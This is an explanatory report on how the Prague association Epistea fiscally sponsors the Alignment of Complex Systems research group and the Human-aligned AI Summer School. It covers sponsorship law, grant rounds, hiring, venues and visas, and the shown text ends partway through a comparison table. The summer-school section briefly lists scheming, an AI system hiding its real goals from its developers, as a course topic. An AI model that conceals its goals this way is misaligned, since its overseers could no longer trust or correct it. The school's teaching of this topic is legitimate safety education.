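# Epistea's fiscal sponsorship of the Alignment of Complex Systems group and the Human-aligned AI Summer School

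## What Epistea is and what a fiscal sponsor does

Epistea is a non-profit association in Prague that handles money and practical work for research groups, courses and events concerned with AI risk and clear thinking. Two of the projects it supports are the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), which has links to Charles University, and the Human-aligned AI Summer School, a four-day course in Prague. Both focus on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend. Epistea's services include fiscal sponsorship, in which it receives a project's grants, holds the money and pays the bills.

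Suppose three researchers want to work together for two years and a funder offers them $200,000. The group is not a legal entity, so it cannot open a bank account, rent an office or employ anyone. One of the researchers could take the money and sign everything in their own name, but they would then be responsible for the group's taxes and debts, and many funders do not pay individuals. The group could also found its own charity, but Ashgro, a US sponsor for AI safety projects, advises in its *FAQs* that this is complex, expensive and slow, and often not worth the trouble for a small or temporary project. A fiscal sponsor lets the researchers use an existing legal entity instead.

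### How fiscal sponsorship works

Convergence Analysis, a US non-profit that researches AI safety and hosts outside teams, describes fiscal sponsorship as an agreement in which an established non-profit acts as the "receiving charity" for a project. The sponsor holds the funds, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose.

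A fiscal sponsorship starts with an agreement, often made before the project has any money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the review of grant applications for donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its March 2026 rules required independent researchers to have an agreement with a sponsor before applying. The Meyer Foundation, a US grantmaker, asks for a signed memorandum or letter with the application, and later for the sponsorship agreement itself.

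The main question for a sponsor and a project is whether the project becomes part of the sponsor. Ashgro generally uses what American lawyers call Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, in which the project legally becomes Ashgro's own and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. The sponsor is then responsible for the project's contracts and debts. In Model C, another common American form, the project remains a separate legal entity and signs its own contracts. The sponsor passes the money on to it as a grant and answers to the funder for how the grant is used. Model C is less help to the three researchers above, because they have no entity to sign with.

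Once a funder approves a grant, it pays the sponsor. Grapevine's *What nonprofits are eligible to receive donations?* describes the usual arrangement, in which the giving platform's foundation sends the money to the sponsoring organisation, which is then responsible for directing it to the project. The sponsor is the legal recipient, and the researchers' rights over the balance depend on their agreement with the sponsor. For this reason, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of grants has separate columns for the organisation that will do the work and the receiving charity.

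In a comprehensive arrangement, the sponsor signs the office lease, the venue booking and the employment contracts, so a hotel with an unpaid invoice would seek payment from the sponsor. As the employer, the sponsor also has to deduct tax and social insurance from wages. Ashgro reminds project leaders that a charity's tax exemption does not cover their salaries. The researchers normally still choose what to study and whom they would like to hire, but they need the sponsor's signature to act on those choices.

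The sponsor also has to track each project's money separately, file its own tax returns and send the funder any reports the grant requires. Project leaders supply receipts and an account of their work. Ashgro gives its project leaders an online portal that shows how much money they have left. Reporting duties depend on who paid the grant. SFF only recommends grants, so the organization that disburses the money sets the conditions, and SFF generally does not follow what grantees do afterwards.

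The sponsor's last duty is to make sure that the money goes to charitable ends, which may mean refusing a project's request. Ashgro's projects must follow the US rules for charities, so Ashgro cannot support a candidate for office and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, even if a project leader thinks a bill would do more for AI safety than another paper. A breach would endanger the sponsor's charitable status, on which all its other projects depend.

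In return, the sponsor keeps an overhead fee. Ashgro's is typically 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, or $10,000 to $20,000 of the $200,000 in the example.

### A Czech association and American money

The term "fiscal sponsor" comes from American charity practice. Under Czech law, Epistea, z.s. is a registered association (*zapsaný spolek*), a legal form governed by the Civil Code of 2012, which took effect at the start of 2014. At least three people with a common interest can found an association. It becomes a legal person when it enters the public register, and can then own property, sign contracts and employ staff in its own name. Its members are not liable for its debts. Business cannot be its main activity, but it may trade on the side to support its main purpose. Any profit must go back into the association's work and administration.

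That is enough for an association to act as a sponsor. But being an association is weak evidence of charitable purpose, because people can form one around almost any shared interest. CZEPS's *Stanovy České psychedelické společnosti, z.s*, the statutes of a society for people who research psychedelics, cite the same part of the Civil Code, and sports clubs use the form too. Foundations and institutes have separate sections of the public register, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Obchodní rejstříky v zemích EU*.

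The difference between an association and a charity in the American sense matters to an American donor, though it may hardly matter to a Czech one. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In such a fund, a donor gives money to a US charity, can claim the tax deduction at once, and later advises the charity where to send the money. Until then the charity owns the money, and it is legally responsible for each payment. According to Ashgro, donor-advised funds and private foundations are the funders that most commonly insist on paying a 501(c)(3) public charity. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charities from tax, and a "public" charity is, roughly, one with a broad base of support or a recognised public function, such as running a school or hospital.

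A Czech association does not normally have US public charity status. An American funder can support it by paying a US charity, which takes responsibility for how the money is used abroad. The funder can also pay the association directly after an equivalency determination, a reasoned finding that the association would qualify as a public charity if it were American. For this, funders usually rely on written advice from a qualified tax practitioner, who examines the association's statutes, activities and several years of accounts. The practitioner checks, among other things, whether anyone could profit privately from the association, where its assets would go if it closed, and whether its income comes from too few donors. If the association does not qualify, or nobody wants to pay for the determination, the funder can instead exercise "expenditure responsibility" under US law. This means investigating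 the association beforehand, restricting the grant by written contract and collecting reports on how the money is spent. A foundation or donor-advised fund that skips these precautions can owe a tax of 20 percent of the grant.

An earlier version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application* required the receiving charity to hold 501(c)(3) status or show that it was the "foreign equivalent". An applicant who could do neither had a good chance of being rejected. The March 2026 rules are worded more loosely, and non-profits in most countries are eligible, except in states that the US has declared foreign adversaries. Charities normally receive the money within about 20 business days of approval, but the donor-advised fund still carries out due diligence, which can add one to three months, a long wait for a group with salaries to pay.

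Paying through a US charity shifts the paperwork but doesn't eliminate it. According to legal notes on international payments collected by Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, a US charity risks its tax exemption if it sends money to individuals overseas without proof of what the money was for. In one case cited in the notes, the US tax authority denied exemption to an organisation that had kept no records of whether the students it helped were eligible. A researcher in Prague may therefore have to document the same expense for both a Czech employer and the American charity the money came through.

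SFF named the Czech association Epistea, z.s. as a receiving charity in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 grant rounds. SFF does not list the legal route for each payment, but the most likely one is an equivalency determination. In 2026, SFF named a different body, Epistea US, as the receiving charity for ACS.

### From workshops to an umbrella organisation

Epistea's original purpose was to research and teach rationality, meaning methods for thinking clearly and forming accurate beliefs. Jan Kulveit, who now leads ACS, founded it in 2019 with a small group of collaborators. Their first event was the Epistea Summer Experiment, a six-day workshop in Prague that summer on how groups can reason well. Participants played a game about depleting shared resources and another in which teams solved problems while one or two members secretly sabotaged them.

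The organisers at Epistea judged the workshop a success, but the first mistake they listed was logistical. They had scheduled the workshop back-to-back with the Human-aligned AI Summer School so that people could attend both, which created "a logistical nightmare" for the organisers. They had also prepared some activities at the last minute, which used up energy they needed for running the event. So Epistea's connection with the summer school predates its work as a service organisation, and its founders had experienced the problems of running events without dedicated operations staff.

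They planned a series of workshops for 2020. The pandemic stopped the series, and most of the original staff moved on to other projects. In 2022, Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor for her own projects. She and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea as an umbrella organisation under her leadership, and they introduced it publicly in May 2023 in Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*.

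At that point Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors. Viktorie Havlíčková was head of operations and Jana Meixnerová head of programmes. The others included an operations associate, a facilities manager, an interior designer and a user experience specialist. Nobody on the list had a title in accounting or law, although accounting was part of the first service Epistea advertised. Operations staff may have done that work, or Epistea may have hired an outside firm, as small Czech associations often do.

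The roster is now three and a half years old and shows only that Kotíková led Epistea in 2023. Epistea's undated profile on the Effective Altruism Forum describes it as an umbrella organisation offering fiscal sponsorship but doesn't name a director. The public Czech register of associations is the authority on who may legally sign for Epistea today. It records each association's purpose, seat and statutory representatives. A funder or prospective project should check it before relying on any name from the announcement.

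### What Epistea offers

In 2023, Epistea advertised four services: fiscal sponsorship, administrative and operations support, events, and ad hoc operations help. As a fiscal sponsor, it offered to manage payments, accounting and overall finances. Its administrative and operations support covered travel and accommodation bookings, reimbursements, visas and unspecified "applications". Its events service covered conferences, retreats and workshops. The team worked mainly in person in Prague but took on projects worldwide, and it described itself as a particularly good fit for projects in the EU.

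Epistea describes fiscal sponsorship more narrowly than Convergence Analysis does. It does not mention employment contracts or oversight of charitable purpose, or specify whether a sponsored project becomes legally part of the association. In practice, Epistea must do some oversight, since a funder that pays it will hold it to the terms of the grant. Each agreement would have to specify whether Epistea also employs the project's researchers. The announcement mentions overhead fees but gives no rate.

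Epistea also ran its own projects. The physically largest was Fixed Point, a five-floor coworking house in Prague with up to 50 desks and a guesthouse, where membership cost 880 euros a month in 2023, according to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space*. It hosted the Prague Fall Season, a concentrated series of events and residencies that brought 350 visitors in 2022. Groups using the house could ask for catering, event logistics or project management, so a team could use Epistea for desks and conference support without having its grants go through Epistea.

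In the 2023 announcement, Epistea wrote that it "supports" ACS, the summer school and PIBBSS, a research programme that compares intelligent behaviour in biological, social and artificial systems. It did not say which of the four services each received, and little can be inferred from the word "supports". In SFF's 2025 and 2026 rounds, for example, PIBBSS's receiving charity was Principles of Intelligence, a body that now shares the programme's name. Simplex, an AI safety research group absent from the 2023 list, had Epistea, z.s. as its receiving charity in 2024 and 2026.

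Grant records are therefore better evidence of sponsorship than a list of supported projects. An entry in SFF's list shows which legal body a grant was recommended for, and in which year. It does not show who employed the staff, and another funder may have paid the same project through a different legal body.

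## How the Alignment of Complex Systems group is funded and hosted

ACS, led by Jan Kulveit, studies what happens when many people, AI systems and institutions interact, whereas much alignment research concerns a single AI system and the people who build or use it. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, names Kulveit in connection with work that treats markets, cultures and AI-assisted institutions as things that can be aligned or misaligned. The survey estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people work on this full time.

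The group's research includes *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. States and companies serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people who lose economic influence find it harder to defend their political influence. The outcome depends largely on whether people who still have votes and property could use AI to protect their interests.

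The other paper, *AI–AI Bias*, by Walter Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues, reports an experiment in which language models chose between pairs of descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models preferred the machine-written descriptions more often than a small group of human raters did. If companies let such models screen offers or applications, people who write without AI could be at a disadvantage.

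### A university institute and an association

Kulveit and the computer scientist Tomáš Gavenčiak, who set up the group together, are members of the Center for Theoretical Study (CTS), a joint institute of Charles University and the Czech Academy of Sciences. CTS's *People* lists institute email addresses for both and describes Kulveit as a theorist of complex systems and AI alignment. Their colleagues at CTS include philosophers, ecologists, archaeologists and economists.

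SFF's grants for ACS go to Epistea rather than CTS, so CTS's known contribution is an academic affiliation for at least two of the group's researchers. CTS's page lists individuals but not ACS as a unit, and it doesn't show whether CTS pays Kulveit or Gavenčiak, or for how many hours. It is also unclear who employs the other researchers and where the group works. The group could work at CTS, in space that Epistea arranges, or partly from home, and its recruitment post, *ACS is hiring*, warns applicants not to expect "a nice office".

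In the documents cited here, neither ACS nor Epistea explains why the group is hosted by both a university and an association, but a likely reason is that each offers different advantages. A university affiliation helps researchers publish, find collaborators and return to academic careers, and ACS tells applicants that its papers keep that return possible. An association can usually hire faster than a university and set its own pay. The salaries ACS advertised in 2025 started at $80,000, well over twice the average Czech wage, and a public university might struggle to match them.

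### Five rounds of recommendations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended money for ACS in five grant rounds, sometimes under the name "Alignment in Complex Systems". Jaan Tallinn was the donor each time, joined in 2026 by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A matching pledge is money the donor promises to give if ACS raises donations elsewhere.

| Round | Standard recommendation | Matching pledge | Receiving charity |
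|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | $425,000 | none | Epistea, z.s. |
| 2023, second half | $58,000 | none | Epistea, z.s. |
| 2024 | $64,000 | none | Epistea, z.s. |
| 2025 | $400,000 | $306,000 | Epistea, z.s. |
| 2026 | $730,000 from Tallinn and $622,000 from Moskovitz | $228,000 | Epistea US |

These figures are recommendations, and the grants may not all have been paid. SFF warns in its announcements that a donor may not complete a grant that is too difficult or slow to arrange. The figures also cover only part of ACS's budget, because the group has had other funders.

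The 2023 figure also understates ACS's funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that round together with Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest donor was also Tallinn. Lightspeed recommended $231,500 for ACS in two instalments, $185,500 and then $46,000, and SFF's own evaluators added $12,000, for a total of $243,500. The $58,000 in SFF's list equals the second instalment plus the $12,000, so it leaves out the first instalment. SFF's evaluators took the Lightspeed amounts into account to avoid funding the same applicants twice, so their $12,000 is a poor measure of what they thought of ACS.

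Even with that correction, the total fell by almost three quarters between 2023 and 2024, then rose elevenfold in 2025. The money SFF expected to distribute grew much more slowly, from $19.86 million in 2024 to $34.92 million in 2025, so ACS's share rose from 0.3 to 2 percent.

### The 2025 recommendation in detail

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $706,000 for ACS in 2025. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), six evaluators, called recommenders, worked in the Main Track and three each in the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. They estimated how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn specified how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software combined these judgements into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

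The Freedom Track recommended $689,000 for ACS, 98 percent of the total. The Main Track recommended $17,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. SFF designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are lukewarm. That can help an unusual group such as ACS, but it also means that nearly all of the funding recommended for ACS depended on the Freedom Track's three recommenders, Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one who chose to remain anonymous.

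A change of evaluators doesn't obviously explain the increase. Watson and Mowshowitz were also on the Freedom Track a year earlier, when it recommended $12,000 for ACS, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The track's total recommendations roughly quadrupled between the two rounds, while its recommendation for ACS grew 57-fold. SFF's announcements don't include the recommenders' reasons or the amounts applicants requested. ACS may have asked for more, and *Gradual Disempowerment* came out between the two rounds.

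#### The advance

ACS had already secured $30,000 of the $706,000 through a speculation grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) name for a fast advance. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 people, called speculators, who can each approve such grants from a budget. A decision can take as little as a week, but the applicant must still submit a full application for the next round.

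SFF deducts the advance from the amount the round later recommends, but the applicant keeps the full advance even if the round recommends less or nothing. In 2025, ACS had a $30,000 advance and a $706,000 recommendation, so it could expect a further $676,000. In 2024, its advance was $40,000 and its recommendation was $64,000, which left $24,000 to come.

Only applicants with a speculation grant are guaranteed a place in the main evaluation, so a small early grant can also lead to a much larger one. SFF adjusts speculators' budgets according to how highly the recommenders later value their grants, which gives speculators an incentive to choose well.

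#### The part that depended on other donors

Another $306,000 of the recommendation was a matching pledge. Tallinn would add $1.50 for every dollar ACS raised from outside donors by 31 December 2025, so ACS needed to raise $204,000 to claim the whole pledge.

| Outside donations | Tallinn's matching money | ACS's total, including the $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | $150,000 | $650,000 |
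| $204,000 | $306,000 | $910,000 |

ACS had some control over these terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants choose the matching rate, the deadline and the amount they want as a standard grant before matching begins. The round figure of $400,000 suggests that ACS requested that amount as its standard grant, and that the recommended funding covered only part of the matching pledge it had proposed. ACS also chose the earliest available deadline. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of September, which left about three months for fundraising.

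Applicants accept the extra work because the software gives more weight to applications that include a pledge, since a pledged dollar also attracts other donors' money. Lower matching rates get more weight because they require more outside money, but they also make the pledge harder to claim. SFF introduced pledges in 2025, so they may account for part of ACS's increase that year.

The money has to come from new sources, so donations from the round's own donors don't count, even if they arrive through an organisation that one of those donors funds. This could exclude funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work but has itself been recommended for Tallinn's money through SFF. The donation also has to reach the recipient before the deadline. Recipients can claim part of a matching pledge, but SFF sets a minimum of $10,000 in matching money per quarter, which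 at ACS's rate meant raising about $6,700.

Tallinn's $306,000 pledge is not legally binding. SFF's grant list records the amount he pledged, but not how much of it ACS claimed.

### Hiring with uncertain income

ACS advertised several full-time research jobs in October 2025, while it still had time to raise matching donations. *ACS is hiring* listed contracts of one to two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, paying $80,000 to $300,000. One role was for a generalist to study gradual disempowerment through economics, history or theory. Another was for a researcher to study the "psychology and sociology" of language models, such as how models describe themselves and how ideologies spread between them. The third was for a machine learning researcher who could turn such ideas into experiments.

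If ACS hired one person for each role at the lowest salary, the three two-year contracts would cost $480,000 in wages, more than the $400,000 that came without a matching condition. If all three were employees in Prague, their employer would also owe social and health insurance contributions of about a third of their gross pay, bringing the total to around $640,000 before travel, Epistea's fee or the salaries of existing staff. At the top salary, $400,000 would pay one person for 16 months.

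A two-year contract that began in January 2026 would run until the end of 2027, well beyond the 2025 grant. Applications for SFF's 2026 Main Round closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce the results in September. ACS would have employed its new researchers for about eight months before it learned what SFF would recommend next. A recommendation of $64,000, the same as in 2024, would not have paid even one of them for a year.

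One-year contracts shift risk from the employer to the researchers, who may have to look for another job within months of arriving. A group can also keep a reserve or delay some start dates until a grant arrives. If a contract outlasts the money, the legal employer still owes the wages, so a sponsor that employs the staff has a direct interest in these decisions. ACS's post listed other drawbacks, including frequent travel, little day-to-day management and research that can be "psychologically hard", but did not mention uncertain funding.

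The 2026 round was ACS's best. The two donors' standard recommendations came to $1,352,000, more than three times the 2025 figure, and Tallinn's conditional matching pledge of $228,000 brought the possible total to $1,580,000. The conditional share of the total fell from 43 to 14 percent. Under the matching rules, Moskovitz's $622,000 would not count towards the match, because he and Tallinn were donors in the same round. At the 2025 rate of $1.50 for every dollar raised, ACS would need $152,000 from others to claim the full pledge.

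### Epistea US

The name Epistea US suggests an American affiliate of the Czech association, but SFF's list does not give its legal form, its purpose or its relationship to the association, and Epistea's 2023 announcement does not describe an American body. Its charitable status is also uncertain, because SFF's "receiving charity" column includes businesses such as Apollo Research PBC and Pronomos Capital Management, LLC.

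If Epistea US is a 501(c)(3) public charity, it could make it simpler for Americans to donate to ACS. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains that a project without its own tax-exempt status can receive tax-deductible grants through such a sponsor. An American who gives directly to a Czech association generally gets no US tax deduction. A US sponsor would therefore be useful to ACS, which has to find outside donors to claim a matching pledge. Of the projects with an Epistea body as their receiving charity, only ACS got a pledge in 2026.

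Wanting to receive money from Tallinn and Moskovitz is a weaker explanation. Both also supported Simplex through Epistea, z.s., in 2026, so the Czech association was evidently still an acceptable recipient.

Another reason for Epistea US may be to employ staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ACS advertised jobs. An American entity can run a US payroll and provide local benefits, which is awkward for an association in Prague. But ACS also advertised jobs in London, and SFF's list contains no Epistea UK. Employers can also hire abroad through contractors or a local payroll company. So the link between Epistea US and the hiring round is an inference, as is the link to American donors.

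The change could also add a step to ACS's finances. If Epistea, z.s. still employs people in Prague, Epistea US would have to send it the money for their wages. Prospective donors can look for Epistea US in the IRS's online search of tax-exempt organisations, and may also want to ask which body would sign ACS's contracts.

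## How the Human-aligned AI Summer School is put on

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is for doctoral students, machine learning researchers and talented students who want to learn about AI alignment. Most of it is technical, and participants should already understand how current AI systems work. The school runs for four days, with lectures, small workshops, expert panels and informal discussion. Unlike a conference, it focuses more on teaching approaches and frameworks than on presenting new results.

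The first school took place in August 2018 and the second in July 2019. The third ran from 4 to 7 August 2022, after a break probably due to the pandemic. There was no school in 2023. The fourth ran from 17 to 20 July 2024, the fifth from 22 to 25 July 2025 and the sixth from 13 to 16 July 2026.

### What the school has taught

The 2018 school had about 15 hours of talks, many of them on how an AI system could learn what people want. Daniel Filan lectured on value learning, in which a system infers people's values from their behaviour. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for the goal that best explains a record of someone's actions. Because people make mistakes, the method needs a model of how they fall short of their goals. Without one, a system could treat a chess player's blunder as deliberate and conclude that the player wanted to lose the queen. Other talks covered how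 limited information and thinking time affect decisions.

Victoria Krakovna spoke about side effects, the needless damage a system might do while pursuing its goal. One remedy is to penalise the system for making situations unreachable. If it breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer reach any situation where the vase is intact. Abram Demski covered the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

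In 2024, one of the Human-aligned AI Summer School's six topics was the methods developers use to align language models. The school also covered interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model, and the evaluation of models' behaviour. The 2025 programme added strategy, including forecasts of AI progress, the economics of AI and gradual disempowerment, the subject of Kulveit's 2025 paper.

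The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025) had ten confirmed speakers. Seven had university affiliations, among them Kulveit and Vojta Kovarik of the Czech Technical University in Prague. Noah Siegel worked at Google DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger, who spoke remotely, worked at Anthropic. The tenth, Standa Fort, had worked at both companies before moving to a start-up.

For 2026, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) announced five themes:

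- The classical arguments for AI risk, and how each has fared against a decade of evidence. One of them concerns scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers.
- Post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into a usable assistant.
- Ways of understanding AI systems, from the study of their internal mechanisms to the "psychology" of language models.
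- Whether capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways.
- Alignment in a society of many people, AI systems and institutions.

The last theme is ACS's main subject, and nine months before the school the group was recruiting a researcher in the psychology of language models. So the school probably also helps ACS find people who might work on its questions.

### Who does the work

Kulveit and Gavenčiak organise the school with others. Gavenčiak, whose part is better documented, applied for the 2022 grant and posted the calls for applications in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It is unclear how the two divide the planning of the programme.

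Epistea's role in the school before 2024 is unclear. It listed the school among its supported projects in May 2023, nine months after the previous school had ended and 14 months before the next. Another association had received the 2022 grant. Epistea may have helped to run the 2022 school, or it may have been counting work it expected to do on the next one.

Epistea's team had relevant experience, having organised the EAGxPrague conference, workshops for the Center for Applied Rationality, and dozens of smaller events. The table compares what is known about each task with the services Epistea advertised in 2023.

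| Task | Who is known to have done it | Matching Epistea service |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for a grant | Gavenčiak, in 2022 | None clearly |
| Receiving the grant | Epistea, for 2024 and 2025 | Fiscal sponsorship |
| Choosing topics and speakers | Unclear, probably the academic organisers | None |
| Calling for applications | Gavenčiak, from 2024 to 2026 | None |
| Selecting participants | Unclear, probably the academic organisers | None |
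| Preparing the venue | The school sought volunteers in 2022 | Events |
| Booking travel and rooms, helping with visas | Unclear | Administrative and operations support |
| Reimbursing expenses | Unclear, probably Epistea since 2024 | Administrative and operations support |
| Recording the talks | Unclear | None named |

The inference that Epistea handles reimbursements is the safest, since the body that holds the money normally has to approve and record each payment. The only evidence that it helps with visas and bookings is that it offered such help to projects in general. The researchers probably select the participants, since this requires judging applicants' knowledge of machine learning, but Epistea's staff could still run the application form and answer emails.

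### The grant and the change of recipient

The organisers need money early because they have to book a venue and invite speakers months before the school opens. Their main known funder has been the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In March 2022, LTFF approved $110,000 for a school of 150 participants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). That left the organisers four to five months to prepare.

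Gavenčiak applied for the grant, but the money went to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, according to Longterm Wiki's *Organize the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School*. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. The association began in 2016 as the Czech equivalent of the movement's local groups, which organise public lectures and charity fundraisers. Longterm Wiki lists 14 other grants to the association, including one for giving books to promising students at Czech science competitions and one of $53,000 for a mindfulness course. The association received money for quite different projects, much as a fiscal sponsor does, whether or not it used the term.

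For the next two schools, LTFF paid Epistea. Neither association has publicly explained the change, but a likely reason is that Epistea, which Kulveit founded, had by then come to specialize in this work.

| School | Recipient | LTFF grant | Planned participants | Grant per planned participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Czech Association for Effective Altruism | $110,000 | 150 | $733 |
| 2024 | Epistea | $160,000 | 130 | $1,231 |
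| 2025 | Epistea | $115,000 | 120 | $958 |

The grant per planned participant rose by 68 percent between 2022 and 2024, then fell by 22 percent. Epistea's fee does not explain the rise. Even a fee of 10 percent, the top of Ashgro's usual range, would have been only $123 of the $1,231. Prices in Prague rose sharply in those years, and the organisers may have asked for more travel support or had less money from elsewhere.

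These figures also don't show what the school costs. Part of its income comes from registration fees, which it waives for some participants. Many participants, or their universities, pay for their travel. The school's budget doesn't include volunteers' work, or the organisers' time if CTS or ACS pays their salaries. The grant may also have covered things that not every participant received, such as hotel rooms.

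The number of participants is also uncertain, because 150, 130 and 120 were planned figures. If only 100 people had come in 2025, the grant would have been $1,150 per person. Costs such as the lecture hall and speakers' flights stay much the same when a few places are empty.

The school still looks cheap by its funder's standards. In February 2023, LTFF approved $72,827 for a two-day workshop that the AI company Conjecture planned to hold in Japan for about 40 researchers. That is about $910 per person per day, compared with $183 for the 2022 summer school. The comparison somewhat favors the school, since half of the workshop's participants were to come from the US and Britain, and an invited researcher costs more to host than a student who pays a fee.

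#### A less certain source of money

Grants became harder to get after the 2022 school. LTFF raised its standard for funding at the end of that year because less money was available. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28 percent of the grants it made earlier in 2022 would not have met the new standard. By July 2023, LTFF had also put on hold about 40 percent of the grants that met the standard. This may be why there was no school in 2023, or the organisers may have been busy with other work.

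Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that LTFF had accepted 23.7 percent of applications in those 11 months, not counting those it rejected at first sight, down from 50 percent in the previous 16 months. The school's organisers obtained a larger grant for 2024 than for 2022 despite the lower acceptance rate.

LTFF has stopped accepting applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. EA Funds, which ran it, has launched the Transformative AI Fund as a replacement. EA Funds announced that the new fund started with about $1 million, so a grant as large as the school's in 2025 would use up more than a tenth of that. The fund's scope includes field-building, meaning work that brings people into AI safety, but it concentrates on early-stage projects, and the school has already run six editions.

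The 2026 announcement does not name a funder, and it is unclear whether LTFF paid for that school before closing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could fund later schools instead, but if it keeps its 2026 timetable, the organisers of a July school would have to apply more than a year ahead.

A gap in funding could also leave the host association with a deficit. When AI Safety Camp, a separate research programme, was preparing an event in Prague, a commenter who knew its finances said that funding problems were unlikely, but thought it would be "less than ideal" if the Czech Association for Effective Altruism had to cover a deficit itself. Epistea would face the same problem if it signed for a venue before a grant was certain. In 2023 it had no institutional funding and relied on project grants and overhead fees.

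### Venue and speakers

The school had university backing from the start. *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an event listing by an outside organisation, Privacy Salon, gives the location of one of the later schools, probably in 2022, as the Center for Theoretical Study, with an address on Břehová street in central Prague. The listing may name the academic host instead of the building used. If the university provided rooms free or at a discount, that would help explain the low grant per participant in 2022.

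Epistea's coworking house, Fixed Point, would have been too small for a school of 120, but it could have housed some speakers or hosted an evening event.

In June 2022, less than two months before the school opened, the organisers also appealed for students and other volunteers to prepare the venues and help with logistics. The appeal ran in *prg.ai newsletter #25*, from an organisation that promotes AI in Prague. Volunteers save money, but somebody has to train them and step in if they don't turn up, and an events team such as Epistea's would be well placed to do that.

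Inviting speakers depends more on the academic organisers, who know the field and many of the people in it. In 2026 they opened applications while they were still confirming speakers, and referred applicants to recordings of earlier schools to show what to expect. A remote talk, like Hubinger's in 2025, saves the cost of a flight and is easier for a busy researcher to accept, but participants lose the chance to talk informally with the speaker in person.

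### Admissions, travel and visas

The organisers review applications on a rolling basis, deciding on each one as it arrives instead of waiting for a common deadline. Early applicants get an answer in time to book cheap flights, and the organisers can see how quickly places are filling. But they have to accept or reject people before they know who else will apply.

In 2026 the organisers expected most places to fill by mid-June, a month before the school. In 2025 places were still open in late June, about four weeks before the start, though the organisers did not say how many. They asked readers to spread the word, especially to technical students and researchers new to alignment, and offered extra financial support. They were pleased with the people they had already accepted, so they may have kept places open rather than lower their standards.

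Late admissions exclude some people in practice. The Czech Republic is in the Schengen area, and citizens of many countries need a visa to enter. A decision normally takes up to 15 days but can take 45. An Indian citizen whom the school accepts in late June might not get a visa in time, regardless of financial support, while a German citizen doesn't need one.

*Travel grant to attend HAAISS Prague 2026* (Chhetri, 2026) shows how tight the schedule can be. Chhetri, a machine learning researcher from Nepal, had a place at the 2026 school with a registration fee waiver, accommodation and $600 towards travel, but still needed about $1,200 for the rest of the airfare, the visa and some meals. Chhetri had to apply for the visa before 25 June, 18 days before the school opened, and could not go ahead without knowing the money was available.

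The visa came late, so Chhetri had to change flights. The change cost 48,822 Nepalese rupees, almost a fifth of the 248,832 rupees (about €1,413) that Chhetri reported spending. The entry for the new flight is dated 15 July, the third day of the school. If Chhetri travelled that day, the delay also meant missing about half the course.

An earlier admission decision would have helped more than a larger travel grant. Epistea advertised visa support, which could include sending invitation letters promptly and telling applicants how long consulates take to process visas. But its staff can only start once the academic organisers have accepted someone, so the two sides need to agree on an early date for deciding on applicants who need visas.

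Travel support also creates work after the school. Participants may pay in rupees or pounds and claim against a dollar grant, while the association keeps its accounts in Czech crowns. Each claim needs a receipt and an exchange rate. If the school reimburses travel only after the trip, participants without savings have to borrow the money, so buying their tickets directly can help them more than a refund.

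### Recordings and later results

The school publishes recordings of its talks, so people can watch them without travelling to Prague. Those who only watch the recordings miss the workshops and the conversations with other participants, which are the main reason many people attend a summer school.

Neither the school's announcements nor LTFF's reports give attendance figures or describe what participants did afterwards. Individual cases are hard to interpret. Chhetri, for example, hoped the school would speed up a move into AI safety research, but was already exploring that move and due to start graduate studies in the autumn. A survey of former participants would also be hard to interpret, because people who apply for a course on alignment are already more likely than others to enter the field. A fairer test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

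## When a small group should use a sponsor

ACS and the summer school both had alternatives to Epistea. A group of two to ten people can found its own charity, have a university manage its money, or pay a sponsor. The best choice depends mainly on how long the group expects to last, how much it spends, and who already employs its members.

| | Own charity | University | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
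| Set-up time | Weeks to register, often months more for US tax exemption | Short for existing staff, longer for new hires | Weeks, if the sponsor has room |
| Running cost | Accounting, administration and filings, even in a year without grants | A share of the grant, which varies by university and funder | Usually 5 to 10 percent among AI safety sponsors |
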